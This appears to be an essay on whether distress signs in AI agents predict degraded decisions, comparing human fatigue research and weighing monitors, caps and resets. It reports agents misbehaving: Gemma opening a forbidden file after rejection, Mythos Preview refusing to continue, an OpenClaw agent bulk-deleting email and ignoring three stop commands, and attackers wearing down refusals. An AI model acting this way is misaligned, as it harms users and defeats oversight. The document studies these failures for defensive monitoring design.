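Most of these cases became public because somebody thought them worth sharing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*, which records the Gemini outbursts, draws on posts on X and Reddit. Users are likely to take a screenshot when a chatbot calls itself a disgrace to the universe, but they may not notice a polite wrong answer, and few post a session in which the model complained and then fixed the bug.

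To judge whether a sign of strain is useful, an operator needs to count sound and degraded decisions, both when the sign appears and when it doesn't. The public record has much more data on some of these four combinations than on others.

| | Next decision sound | Next decision degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of strain | Examples but no count: most answer thrashing, the apology after 847 attempts | Examples but no count: the reported deletion of Gemini's files, possibly the false proof |
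| No sign of strain | No count, though probably most sessions | Examples but no count: some of Mythos Preview's refusals to continue |

No one knows, for any deployed model, how many decisions are sound or degraded when the model shows signs of strain and when it doesn't. Anthropic's classifiers detected negative emotion in about 1–2% of cases when Mythos Preview was in use, but the published figures don't show how many decisions were degraded in those cases or in the rest.

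Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 of 10,000 sessions show distress and 40 of those later fail. If 1,960 of the 9,800 calm sessions also fail, the failure rate is 20% in both groups, and distress does not predict failure. If only 196 of the calm sessions fail, their failure rate is 2%, and distressed sessions fail ten times as often. If users published only the distressed sessions that failed, the public would see the same 40 transcripts in both cases.

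The size of the first row does set one limit. The share of failures that a sign can catch is at most

P(S) / P(F),

where P(S) is the share of sessions with the sign and P(F) is the share that fail. If 1.7% of sessions show distress and 5% fail, an alarm based on distress would catch at most 34% of the failures, even if every distressed session failed. If 10% fail, the limit is 17%. A more sensitive sign, such as an internal reading with a low threshold, would raise the limit but also produce more false alarms.

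Filling in the table requires reading sessions that nobody found remarkable. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic review of 6,390 test transcripts for refusals, faulty tool use and characteristic failures, so work on this scale is feasible. Because distress is rare, a random sample of 1,000 sessions might contain fewer than 20 distressed ones. It is more efficient for an operator to take every session with the sign and a random sample of the rest. Someone who can't see the model's tone can then judge the next decision in each session, which gives the failure rate for both rows. Recording the number of turns and rejections also lets the operator compare sessions under similar pressure.

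## Human fatigue research: decline, self-perception and rotation

Research on human fatigue has long compared signs of strain with the decisions that follow, a comparison that is missing for deployed agents. Researchers can record how long someone has worked, how tired the person feels and how well the person then performs. Their methods and some of their mistakes are more useful for studying agents than their effect sizes, which don't transfer because human fatigue builds up in a body and a frozen model has nothing similar.

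### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen were missing German submarines that appeared on their radar. In 1943 the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small equal steps and reported when it occasionally made a double step. Most of the decline in detection came within the first half-hour. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive that long without mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

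Psychologists call this growing failure to detect targets the vigilance decrement. Responses can slow down too. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, describes an experiment in which people responded more slowly as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on, then improved after an interruption.

The early drop and later flattening look like the pattern in many long conversations with models. But a pause that gives a person time to recover changes nothing for a frozen model.

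Skilled work outside the laboratory doesn't always show the decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that experts reading mammograms mostly got better with time on task. It suggests several reasons. A mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants, while a radar signal soon disappears. Mammograms are also more varied than a radar display, and the readers may care more about the result. The paper also cites a study that found only limited evidence of a decline among 22 airport baggage screeners, who controlled how long they looked at each image. That sample is too small to rule out a modest decline.

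An agent's work is closer to mammography in this respect, because a tool result stays in the context until the harness removes it. The model can still overlook the result, as models often do with documents from the middle of a conversation, but not because the result appeared only briefly.

Airports can also measure how well screeners detect threats during ordinary work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that inserts pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives into X-ray images of real luggage. The airport knows which bags contain a fictional threat, so it can count how many each screener finds without relying on screeners' own reports of how alert they feel.

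An operator can use almost the same method on agents by inserting a question with a known answer into a long session. The method has two drawbacks in both settings. Planted threats change the work they are meant to measure, because screeners report fewer threats when threats are rare and the software makes them more common. Each worker also sees only a few test items in a short period, so the method would detect only a large drop in performance. Şenol's formula implies the same limit for a single conversation.

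### Felt sleepiness and measured lapses

The closest human parallel to a sign of strain that doesn't track performance is in a sleep experiment that Van Dongen and co-authors published in 2003. The 48 healthy adults in the study either spent 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed each night for two weeks or went without sleep for three nights. The researchers repeatedly tested their alertness and thinking and asked how sleepy they felt.

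Performance in the 4-hour and 6-hour groups worsened throughout the two weeks, and it fell further with less sleep. Reported sleepiness rose at the start but increased only slightly afterwards, and it did not differ significantly between the two groups. By the end, the participants seemed largely unaware of how impaired they were.

A simple count did much better. Lapses in alertness rose almost in a straight line with the total time that people had spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours at a stretch. If w_i is the length in hours of the i-th unbroken stretch awake, the total excess is

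E = Σ (w_i − 15.84).

Someone who misses one night's sleep is awake for about 40 hours in a single stretch, an excess of about 24. Treating all the time in bed as sleep gives these rough totals:

| Condition | Excess hours awake |
|---|---|
| 8 hours in bed for 14 nights | 2 |
| One night without sleep | 24 |
| 6 hours in bed for 14 nights | 30 |
| Two nights without sleep | 48 |
| 4 hours in bed for 14 nights | 58 |

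The ordering fits the measured results. soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out that after two weeks, only the group sleeping 4 hours a night did as badly as people who had gone two nights without sleep. People often attribute that result to the 6-hour group, which on lapses reached the level of one night without sleep.

An agent's equivalent of hours awake is its number of turns and rejections. The sleep experiment shows that hours awake can predict errors better than a worker's report of how they feel, even when the feeling is real and has the same cause as the errors. A model's self-report is a weaker basis for prediction than a worker's, because training can easily change what a model writes about itself.

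Other sleep experiments show parts of the same pattern. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men's average sleepiness score rose from 3.22 to 4.66 by the fourth day of short sleep, then only to 4.73 by the seventh. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, people allowed 5 hours a night had lapses that increased more than two and a half times as fast in the second week as in the first. With 6.5 hours, lapses increased at about the same rate in both weeks. These were different experiments, so they can't show that the men whose sleepiness levelled off were also getting worse.

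Felt sleepiness doesn't always level off either. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* reviews several experiments in which it jumped after the first short night and then rose modestly, and one in which it didn't increase after the first night but built up strongly from the second. An organisation that wanted to rely on workers' own ratings would therefore have to check them against performance in the conditions where it would use them.

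### Judges, nurses and the order of cases

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions makes the later ones worse. Its most famous evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on parole requests. Each judge heard about 23 cases a day, for roughly six minutes each, and took two food breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and returned to about 65% after a break.

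Danziger and colleagues suggested that mentally depleted judges fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings did take longer, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2, and needed longer written verdicts. The result held after adjusting for the severity of the crime, earlier prison terms and other facts in the case file.

The main dispute is about the order of the cases. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, who interviewed people involved in the hearings, replied that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

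Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, raised a subtler problem. He simulated a judge who never tires and never makes a mistake, but who avoids starting a long case just before a break. Favourable cases take longer, so they tend to get moved to the start of the next session. In his example, with five minutes left, the judge could still fit in 46% of the unfavourable cases but only 12% of the favourable ones. If 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, the share among those heard in the last five minutes would be

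(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

The simulated decline looked much like the real one, but it disappeared when Glöckner removed the simulated judge's rough idea of how long the next case would take. Danziger and colleagues say the real judges lacked this foresight. Even without it, the decline came back when he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study had done, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before.

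Two of the original researchers have since studied new data from the same parole boards. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker decline over 804 rulings, from about 60% to around 30%. The decline didn't depend on whether the prisoner had a lawyer, and there was little sign that judges were aiming for a set session length. These findings make it harder to dismiss the effect as an accident of scheduling, though a replication by a team with no stake in the first result would be more persuasive.

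A falling rate of parole still doesn't show that the later decisions were worse, because the judges may have been too lenient earlier. Meier and colleagues also recorded who returned to prison, and they estimate that each additional percentage point in the chance of parole lowered a prisoner's chance of returning by 0.6 points. If that is right, some of the refusals late in a session were mistakes by that measure. The estimate depends on the same disputed assumption that the order of cases was arbitrary.

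The best test of decision fatigue so far found no evidence of it. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line who rate how urgently each caller needs care. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. They expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings and to choose the rating they usually gave for that type of problem more often.

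The shift pattern allowed a fair comparison because, in the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift and nurses who had just started took calls from the same queue. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and the second for 0.6 hours. Over 9,648 calls, the ratings of the nurses who had worked longer were only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale. A second comparison, between calls just before and just after a break, found a difference of about the same size in the opposite direction. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the expected one.

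Comparing the same records by time of day alone would have supported the opposite conclusion. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the callers probably differed, since people with minor problems may wait for their local clinic to open. Much of the earlier evidence for decision fatigue comes from such comparisons.

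Their study didn't measure how tired the nurses felt or check whether the ratings were right. Nurses could have given more ratings that were too high and more that were too low without changing their average rating.

Some studies do measure accuracy. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. Forecasts were less accurate on days when an analyst had issued many. But analysts can partly choose what to forecast and when, so the later forecasts may have been about companies they knew less well.

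An operator comparing an agent's early and late decisions faces the same difficulty. If easy tickets close quickly and hard ones stay open all afternoon, the agent will seem to deteriorate even if its decisions are as good as they would have been in the morning. Following the Swedish design, the operator could address this by assigning each new ticket at random to a long-running session or a fresh one.

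### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues' explanation drew on ego depletion, the theory that self-control uses up a limited resource. According to the theory, someone who has just resisted a plate of biscuits has less self-control left for the next task. Researchers published hundreds of experiments supporting it, and most used a first task of only a few minutes.

Large replications then found almost no effect. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,100 people and found an effect of d = 0.04, where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) combined results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people and found d = 0.06. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. In an exploratory analysis of the second project, the effect was larger among people who reported more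 fatigue.

Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did find an effect in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, where they made the first task much harder. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a test in which they had to suppress an automatic eye movement, then took a second test of self-control. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between samples.

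Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts this result but denies that it vindicates the theory. He argues that half an hour of hard mental work produces ordinary fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century, and that the earlier findings from brief tasks remain unsupported. On the defenders' side, *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), which appeared before Dang and colleagues' results, already describes the effect as well replicated and recommends longer and stronger tasks. The two sides now largely agree about what happens when people tire, but still disagree about what to call it.

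Even the larger effect would be a poor predictor of one person's performance. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.33 means that a randomly chosen tired person does worse than a randomly chosen rested person about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is close to the 58% obtained from the internal readings in Gemma.

Inzlicht also notes that the leading theories explain fatigue in terms of motivation. Tired people become less willing to make an effort, though they may still be able to. Gemma broke rules after rejection without getting worse at arithmetic, which is a loose parallel. But nothing suggests that effort becomes more burdensome for a model as a session continues.

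Ego depletion is a warning for research on strained agents. The theory was plausible, matched everyday experience and had the support of many small studies, yet the effect of a brief task nearly vanished when laboratories agreed on their methods in advance. Most of the evidence that strain affects an agent's decisions resembles those early studies, because it comes from one or two models and from analyses that the researchers adjusted after seeing the data.

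### Confessing under pressure

Police interrogation is the closest human parallel to a user insisting on a falsehood. Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016) studied a mild version of it in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*. They told participants that pressing the Escape key would destroy research data. In the last session, some participants slept in the laboratory overnight and others stayed awake. In the morning, the researchers asked each participant to sign a summary of their activities that falsely stated they had pressed the key.

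UC Irvine's *Sleep deprivation one reason people give false confessions* reports the share of participants who signed when first asked and the share who signed after further urging. Readers can use these figures to calculate what share of those who refused at first signed later.

| | Signed at first request | Signed at second, of those who had refused | Signed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-deprived | 50% | 36% | 68% |
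| Rested | 18% | 26% | 39% |

Some reports exaggerate the first result. The Innocence Project's *Study Reveals Lack of Sleep Can Cause False Confessions* (2016) says sleep-deprived people were 4.5 times more likely to confess. That figure is an odds ratio, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Sleep Deprivation Linked to False Confessions*. Sleep-deprived people confessed 50% of the time and rested people 18%, so the ratio of the probabilities is about 2.8.

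Both groups faced the same request, and the sleep loss came before it, so the experiment separates the person's state from the pressure. The rejection experiments on models don't separate the two. The nearest equivalent for a model is steering.

The second request is a weaker test of whether pressure wears people down. Among the rested participants, the rate rose from 18% to 26%, and fixed differences in how easily people are persuaded can't explain a rise. But the researchers used stronger wording the second time, which may explain it. Among the sleep-deprived, the rate fell, as it does for most models under repeated attack.

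Self-report was more informative here than in the two-week sleep experiment. Berkowitz, Frenda and colleagues report in *Feeling sleepy* that participants who rated themselves as especially sleepy were more likely to confess falsely whether or not they had slept, so the rating added information beyond whether they had slept. This doesn't contradict the finding that sleepiness ratings level off. A rating can identify which people are more at risk on a given morning without showing that the same person is worse off than a week ago. Similarly, a sign of strain may identify which AI agents are more at risk but fail to track one agent's decline over time, or the reverse.

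The stakes in the experiment were low, and some tired students may have signed without reading carefully. Real cases involve far more pressure. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* reports that interrogations lasted 16 hours on average in the proven false confessions that Drizin and Leo studied in 2004. It also describes Danial Williams, an American sailor who falsely confessed to murder between five and six in the morning after eleven hours of questioning.

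The average length of interrogations that led to false confessions can't show how much a longer interrogation raises the risk of one. That would also require counting the equally long interrogations in which innocent people did not confess. Published transcripts of distressed chatbots also lack such a comparison.

Long interrogations also combine several possible causes of confession. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* sets out the theory that accusation exhausts a finite capacity for self-control. This is close to the version of ego depletion that failed to replicate. *European exonerations*, a study of wrongful convictions, observes that people under pressure may confess to escape the situation, and that longer or more frequent interrogations are harder to resist. Sleep loss adds to this, and each extra hour gives the police more chances to ask for a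 confession.

Of these, only the extra chances clearly apply to an agent, though a partial concession may also remain in its context. Operators would do better to count attempts and look for concessions than to measure the session in hours.

### Duty limits, shorter shifts and hand-offs

Many industries limit how long people may work, whether or not they feel tired. Lorry drivers in the European Union must take a break after four and a half hours. McGraw mentions this rule alongside the parole study in *Does justice depend on eating a sandwich?* European airport rules normally restrict X-ray screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review. In the United States, the maximum duty period for a two-pilot airline crew is between 9 and 14 hours, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes.

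Such limits are easy to check and hard to dispute, but they treat everybody alike. If screeners who set their own pace decline as little as the 22 in the airport study did, the limits make some of them stop work long before their performance falls. American aviation rules allow for this by letting an airline use a different schedule if it can show, with data on its own crews, that the schedule is at least as safe. Pilots must also declare before a flight that they are fit for duty, but the hour limits still apply, which is sensible given how poorly people judge their own impairment.

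A time limit of this kind makes little sense for an agent, because an hour of waiting for a slow tool adds almost nothing to its context, while an hour of rapid replies can fill it. A better limit would be on something that changes the model's input, such as the number of turns, failed attempts or tokens.

Replacing a tired worker doesn't always reduce errors. In 2020, Landrigan and co-authors reported a trial in six American children's intensive-care units that compared a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more for doctors in training with one that limited shifts to 16 hours. Each unit used both schedules at different times. The doctors made 79.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule with long shifts and 97.1 on the one with shorter shifts.

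Workload might explain that result, but fatigue can't. Each doctor looked after 6.7 patients on average under the long schedule and 8.8 under the short one, because the hospitals had to spread their doctors over more shifts. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the shorter shifts were no longer significantly associated with errors. Under the short schedule, errors rose in three units, stayed about the same in two and fell in one.

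The trial is therefore poor evidence that rest is useless. It shows that a schedule can remove one cause of error and add another, which researchers would have overlooked if they had counted only hours of sleep. An operator who restarts agents more often could likewise overlook new errors by recording only that frustration fell. A better measure would be errors across the whole task, including work that the new session repeats or leaves undone.

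Shorter shifts also mean more hand-offs, in which one doctor passes patients to another and can leave out information. The trial didn't isolate the effect of these extra hand-offs, but a 2014 study of nine hospitals by Starmer and co-authors shows how much hand-off quality can matter. The hospitals trained doctors in a method called I-PASS, in which the departing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back.

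Per 100 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 and cases of preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken hand-offs took about as long as before. The study compared each hospital before and after the training, so other improvements over the same period may have contributed.

Most of this applies directly to agents. A fresh context is like a new doctor who has not had a bad night but knows nothing about the patient, so it must get everything it needs from the note, the files or the log. Mistakes in an agent's note are also harder to catch. An incoming doctor can check a colleague's belief by examining the patient, but a new session may have no reason to question a number in its instructions. A program wrote the summaries that helped so much in Şenol's experiment, whereas a model that had lost count of the crates would have passed on the wrong number.

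## Which monitoring and reset policies the evidence supports

An alarm is worth using only if it flags decisions that need checking often enough to justify the effort wasted on those that don't. The readings from Gemma 3 27B provide a rough estimate of how often it would do so, which can serve as a baseline for judging the alternatives.

### What an alarm is worth

If the readings before sound decisions and those before bad ones follow normal curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart, the log-odds of a bad decision rise by d for each standard deviation of the reading. Jhaveri and colleagues found a rise of 0.27, so d is about 0.27. This is approximate because their analysis also adjusts for the number of rejections. The AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives about 0.58.

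If the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of sound decisions trigger the alarm, it catches a share

c = 1 − Φ(1.645 − d)

of the bad ones, which is about 8%. If a share π of all decisions is bad, the share of alarms that are correct is

πc / [πc + 0.05(1 − π)].

If 1% of decisions are bad, 1.7% of alarms would flag a bad one. Out of 10,000 decisions, the alarm would catch about 8 of the 100 bad ones and go off on 495 good ones.

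A stronger signal or a higher rate of bad decisions improves the result. All the rows keep false alarms at 5% of sound decisions.

| Separation d | AUROC | Bad decisions caught | Correct alarms if 1% are bad | Correct alarms if 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.58 | 8% | 1.7% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 5% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 11% | 59% |
| Catches everything | – | 100% | 17% | 69% |

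If 1% of decisions were bad, an alarm that caught all of them but also flagged 5% of good decisions would be false about five times in six. When failures are rare, an operator gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few failures.

If a check always finds the problem, the weak alarm is useful only when catching one bad decision is worth between 60 and 104 checks. About 1 in 60 of the decisions it flags is bad, compared with 1 in 104 of the rest. The operator should therefore check every decision if catching a bad one is worth more than 104 checks, and none if it is worth less than 60. For a signal with d = 2, the range is 9 to 261 checks.

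Gemma misbehaved on at least half of its opportunities in that experiment, so most alarms there would have been correct. But an agent that breaks rules that often should not have access to the answer key.

### Tone and internal readings

Ratings of how frustrated Gemma sounded did not predict misbehaviour, so we have no positive figure for distressed text to put into the calculation. Most newer models also rarely produce such text. Scoring a reply takes one call to a judge model. The scores may still be worth collecting, because Anthropic's staff used signs of negative emotion to find badly framed training tasks. That is a reason to read the flagged sessions at the end of the week, but not to interrupt an agent automatically.

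Some evidence supports using internal probes, but only a developer or someone running an open model can read the activations. The operator would also have to recalibrate the probe for every new model. They could instead count rejections, which takes almost no effort. Going from seven neutral replies to seven rejections raised Gemma's log-odds of misbehaviour by about 0.64. A probe reading would have to rise by more than two standard deviations to indicate the same increase.

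Jhaveri and colleagues recommend monitoring these states as an early warning, especially in long tasks at the edge of a model's competence, where failures pile up. Their results so far are too weak to support this. The evidence better supports their proposal to give a model a history of successes and failures before testing it for deployment. Most evaluations start from a fresh context, so they test a model in only one condition. Without such a history, an evaluation of Gemma would have missed the rise in rule-breaking that follows rejection. Developers can add these histories today, though test runs will take longer.

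Anyone who does install an alarm needs to know its false-alarm rate, which takes more quiet sessions than one might expect. If an alarm stays silent in n sessions where nothing goes wrong, Şenol gives the highest false-alarm rate per session still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Twelve silent sessions leave room for a rate of 22%. Getting the limit down to 5% takes 59.

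### Checking the answers instead

Instead of relying on signs of strain, an operator can test the agent directly by asking it questions with known answers at regular intervals, preferably in a copy of the conversation. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of bombs into X-ray scans. Each question makes the model process the whole context again, so the test takes more computation as the session gets longer.

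The questions used to monitor an agent have to resemble the decisions that matter. After seven rejections, Gemma corrected arithmetic as well as before but was more likely to open the forbidden file, so regular arithmetic questions would not have revealed the change.

A single session also yields too few answers. By Şenol's bound, detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% takes about 109 answers, which would take more than a thousand turns if the agent gets one test question every ten turns. Pooling answers across sessions solves this. In Şenol's simulations, a monitor on one conversation reliably detected only drops of about 50 points within 33 turns. Pooling six conversations lowered this to 20 points, and pooling eighteen lowered it to 10. On recorded conversations, pooling by six detected every scheduled increase in difficulty in the two models held back for validation. However, it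 also raised an alarm in one of the four pools where the difficulty never changed, and four pools are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

Operators can use data pooled across sessions to detect that agents have got worse in general, perhaps after a model update or a change to the instructions, but not to identify which individual sessions went wrong.

The most direct way to check a single decision is to put the same question to the model in a fresh context, because that comparison defines a degraded decision. Şenol recommends this kind of re-query but tested only a related measure, the difference in the model's readiness to answer with and without its own earlier replies in view. The persistence of that gap predicted a later gap in readiness with an AUROC of 0.63, and the most recent gap alone did slightly better, at 0.67. The measure mostly detected a gap that already existed.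 That makes it unsuitable as an early warning, but an operator who compares answers just before the agent acts can still stop the action.

Nobody has yet measured how well comparing an agent's answer with a fresh copy's works under hostile pressure. Suppose 1% of decisions are bad, and the fresh copy disagrees with 80% of those and, because models sample their replies at random, with 5% of sound ones. Then 14% of the disagreements would point to a real problem, and the check would catch ten times as many bad decisions as the alarm based on Gemma's readings. The fresh copy needs the relevant facts but should not get the argument. If the operator pastes in the user's false claims, both copies may give the same wrong answer. They also share the same weights, so the check will miss mistakes that the model makes in every context. A second call for every reply would be wasteful, but for a refund,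 a deletion or a payment the added expense is small.

### Limits on turns and attempts

Microsoft tried the simplest policy, a cap on conversation length, in February 2023, when its new Bing chatbot gave users bizarre replies in long sessions. It allowed 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and its reply. After 5 turns, the user had to start a new topic. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* says that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". The company's statement, quoted in Bowden's *Microsoft limits Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic*, adds that the context "needs to be cleared" at the end of each session and tells users to click a broom icon for a fresh start.

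By the following Tuesday, Microsoft had raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023). Search Engine Land reported within five days of the original cap that Microsoft planned a daily limit of 100 and would stop counting ordinary searches towards it.

Microsoft justified the cap by saying that the vast majority of people found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those figures suggest that the cap inconvenienced few people, but they leave out conversations that ran to ten or fifteen turns, and they don't show that the risk of a bad reply rose at the sixth turn. Microsoft was facing embarrassing screenshots and had good reason to act before it had such evidence, but the episode is weak evidence for any particular limit.

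Later research gives such a cap mixed support. A five-turn limit comes too late to prevent the losses in sharded tasks, which appear by the second turn, or most false concessions, which come at the first pushback. It would have prevented much of the collapse in Şenol's hundred-turn conversations, but only by ending the task, and an agent repairing software can't stop after five steps.

A limit on failed attempts fits agents better. A limit of a dozen would have stopped Mythos Preview long before it had tried a broken tool 847 times, and a limit also gives attackers fewer chances. It will also stop some tasks that the next attempt would have completed. An operator can estimate how often this would happen by using old logs to calculate how often each attempt succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. Once that rate is too low to justify another attempt, the agent should ask for help. For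 attackers, the count should follow the user's account, because otherwise they could reset it by starting a new session.

### Resets triggered by uncertainty

ERGO, a system by Khalid and colleagues, restarts a conversation when the entropy of a reply rises by more than a set threshold. The model first rewrites all of the user's messages so far as one prompt. A new instance then answers from that prompt alone, and the conversation continues from its answer.

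On five kinds of sharded tasks, GPT-4o averaged 75.6 with these resets, 51.4 without them, and 79.2 when it received the whole task in one message. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn, which needs no measure of uncertainty, raised the average only to 57.4.

The resets alone probably don't explain a gain that large. GPT-4o triggered a reset about once every 51 shards on average, and a task has about six shards, so perhaps one conversation in eight or nine contained a reset. If that average holds across the tasks, there were too few resets to raise the overall score by 24 points. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without resets from Laban and colleagues' earlier experiment instead of rerunning those conversations, so other differences between the two sets of runs may explain part of the gap.

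Their comparison of reset rules is more informative because they ran all the rules themselves. On database queries, ERGO raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate by 40 points, while resetting every five shards raised it by 26. ERGO used 96 resets and the fixed rule used 44, so some of ERGO's advantage may come from resetting more often. But when the threshold was set to zero, the system reset most often and did no better than at the chosen setting, and sometimes worse.

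The same calibration method also led to different reset rates in different models. For both GPT-4.1 and Phi-4, Khalid and colleagues set the threshold at a level that 10% of turns exceeded on a set of arithmetic problems. Across the full range of tasks, GPT-4.1 then reset once in 38 shards and Phi-4 once in 7. They interpret this difference as the method adapting to a weaker model's confusion. It also means that an operator who calibrates the threshold on one kind of task can't tell how often the system will reset on another.

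Each reset requires two extra passes through the model, one to rewrite the prompt and one to answer it. The rewriting can lose or blur details, which the researchers call semantic drift, and it discards the model's replies. Discarding the replies helps when they contain mistakes but hurts when they contain a result that the user has since relied on.

The simulated users in these tests were cooperative. If a user were hostile, the rewritten prompt might drop the insults but keep the false claims as requirements. ERGO is worth trying on long, cooperative tasks that arrive in pieces, but no evidence yet supports using it as a defence against pressure.

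### What a reset or a summary can lose

Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, lost control of an agent after a summary dropped one instruction. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent with access to her email, to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in her account, quoted by Willison (2026), "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting email in bulk. She told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

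The diagnosis is Yue's own, and one case can't show how often summaries omit instructions. But nobody had insulted or contradicted the agent before it went wrong, and its comments in the screenshot are businesslike remarks about clearing old mail, so monitoring for distress would not have caught the problem.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* describes one remedy, a separate memory file whose contents survive compaction. The agent added to that file after the incident. Other people suggested a larger context window or a second agent to watch the first. A memory file keeps the instruction in the model's context, but the model may still fail to follow it. A harness that refuses to delete anything without the user's confirmation works whatever the context contains, even if the agent never reads a message telling it to stop.

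A full restart loses more than compaction does. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari give the example of an engineer who has spent twelve turns on a slow data pipeline and wants to explore a different programming language. In a new conversation, the engineer has to restate the 10-gigabyte files, the 45-minute running time, the one-hour maintenance window and everything already tried, and may forget something. They propose saving checkpoints and starting a new branch from a checkpoint instead. In their test, branches kept the groundwork and held 58% fewer messages than the unbroken conversations (13 instead of 31).

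The same method would suit an agent under pressure. An operator could restore the last checkpoint before the abuse began, which keeps the facts of the task and removes the abuse. If the user also made a valid correction while being abusive, someone has to add it to the restored context.

A restart also erases the agent's record of an attacker. After the agent has refused eleven versions of a request for another customer's address, the twelfth looks suspicious however innocently the attacker phrases it, but a fresh copy sees only the twelfth. Erasing the history can help against a gradual attack like Crescendo, because it removes the partial answers that the attack builds on. Whether a reset helps therefore depends on the attack, but a reset that also restores the attacker's allowance of attempts helps only the attacker. The operator should keep a count and a short description of the earlier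 attempts outside the context and pass them to the new session.

Starting a new chat doesn't always clear a chatbot's context. Claude's optional memory, for example, can bring context from one chat into another, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).

The evidence gives little support for changing the model without clearing the context. When Soligo and colleagues had other models continue Gemma's most distressed replies, none recovered consistently. The evidence is stronger for passing a disputed question to a model that reasons at length, since two recent models abandoned none of their correct answers to logic puzzles when they used maximum reasoning. The new model needs a clean statement of the question.

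Switching models can also make an attack easier. A request that has failed nine times is probably one of the harder ones to get past that model, and restarting the same model doesn't change that. Another model may or may not refuse it as reliably. In the earlier invented set of 100 requests, the next try succeeds 3.4% of the time after nine failures. If a second model were equally vulnerable overall but resisted different requests, the attacker's chance would return to 10.5%.

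### Keeping the facts outside the conversation

Much of what a reset might lose never needed to be in the conversation. In the strongest result for any policy here, models were 52 to 59 points more accurate when they received a verified record of the current state instead of the full history. Şenol reports that using this record also cut the input at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred, which made the models much cheaper to run.

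Somebody has to build it, however, and it suits only work whose facts can be stored as structured records, such as orders, balances, stock or appointments. A summary written by the model is a weaker substitute, as Yue's inbox case suggests. An operator can improve on that summary by having a program copy the user's restrictions word for word into every new context, so that the model condenses only the narrative.

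### A support agent and a hostile customer

In a hypothetical case, an online shop gives refunds within 30 days. A customer who bought headphones 75 days ago wants $400 back and tells the shop's agent that the order was 20 days ago. When the agent disagrees, the customer calls it useless, repeats the date, claims that a manager has already approved the refund and asks again. The agent apologizes more and more in its replies.

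The apologies alone should change nothing. The shop's program reads the order date from the database and puts it in the record the agent receives at every turn, so the false date is never the most recent one the agent has seen. A member of staff can correct the database if the customer has proof of a later delivery, but the customer can't change it by insisting.

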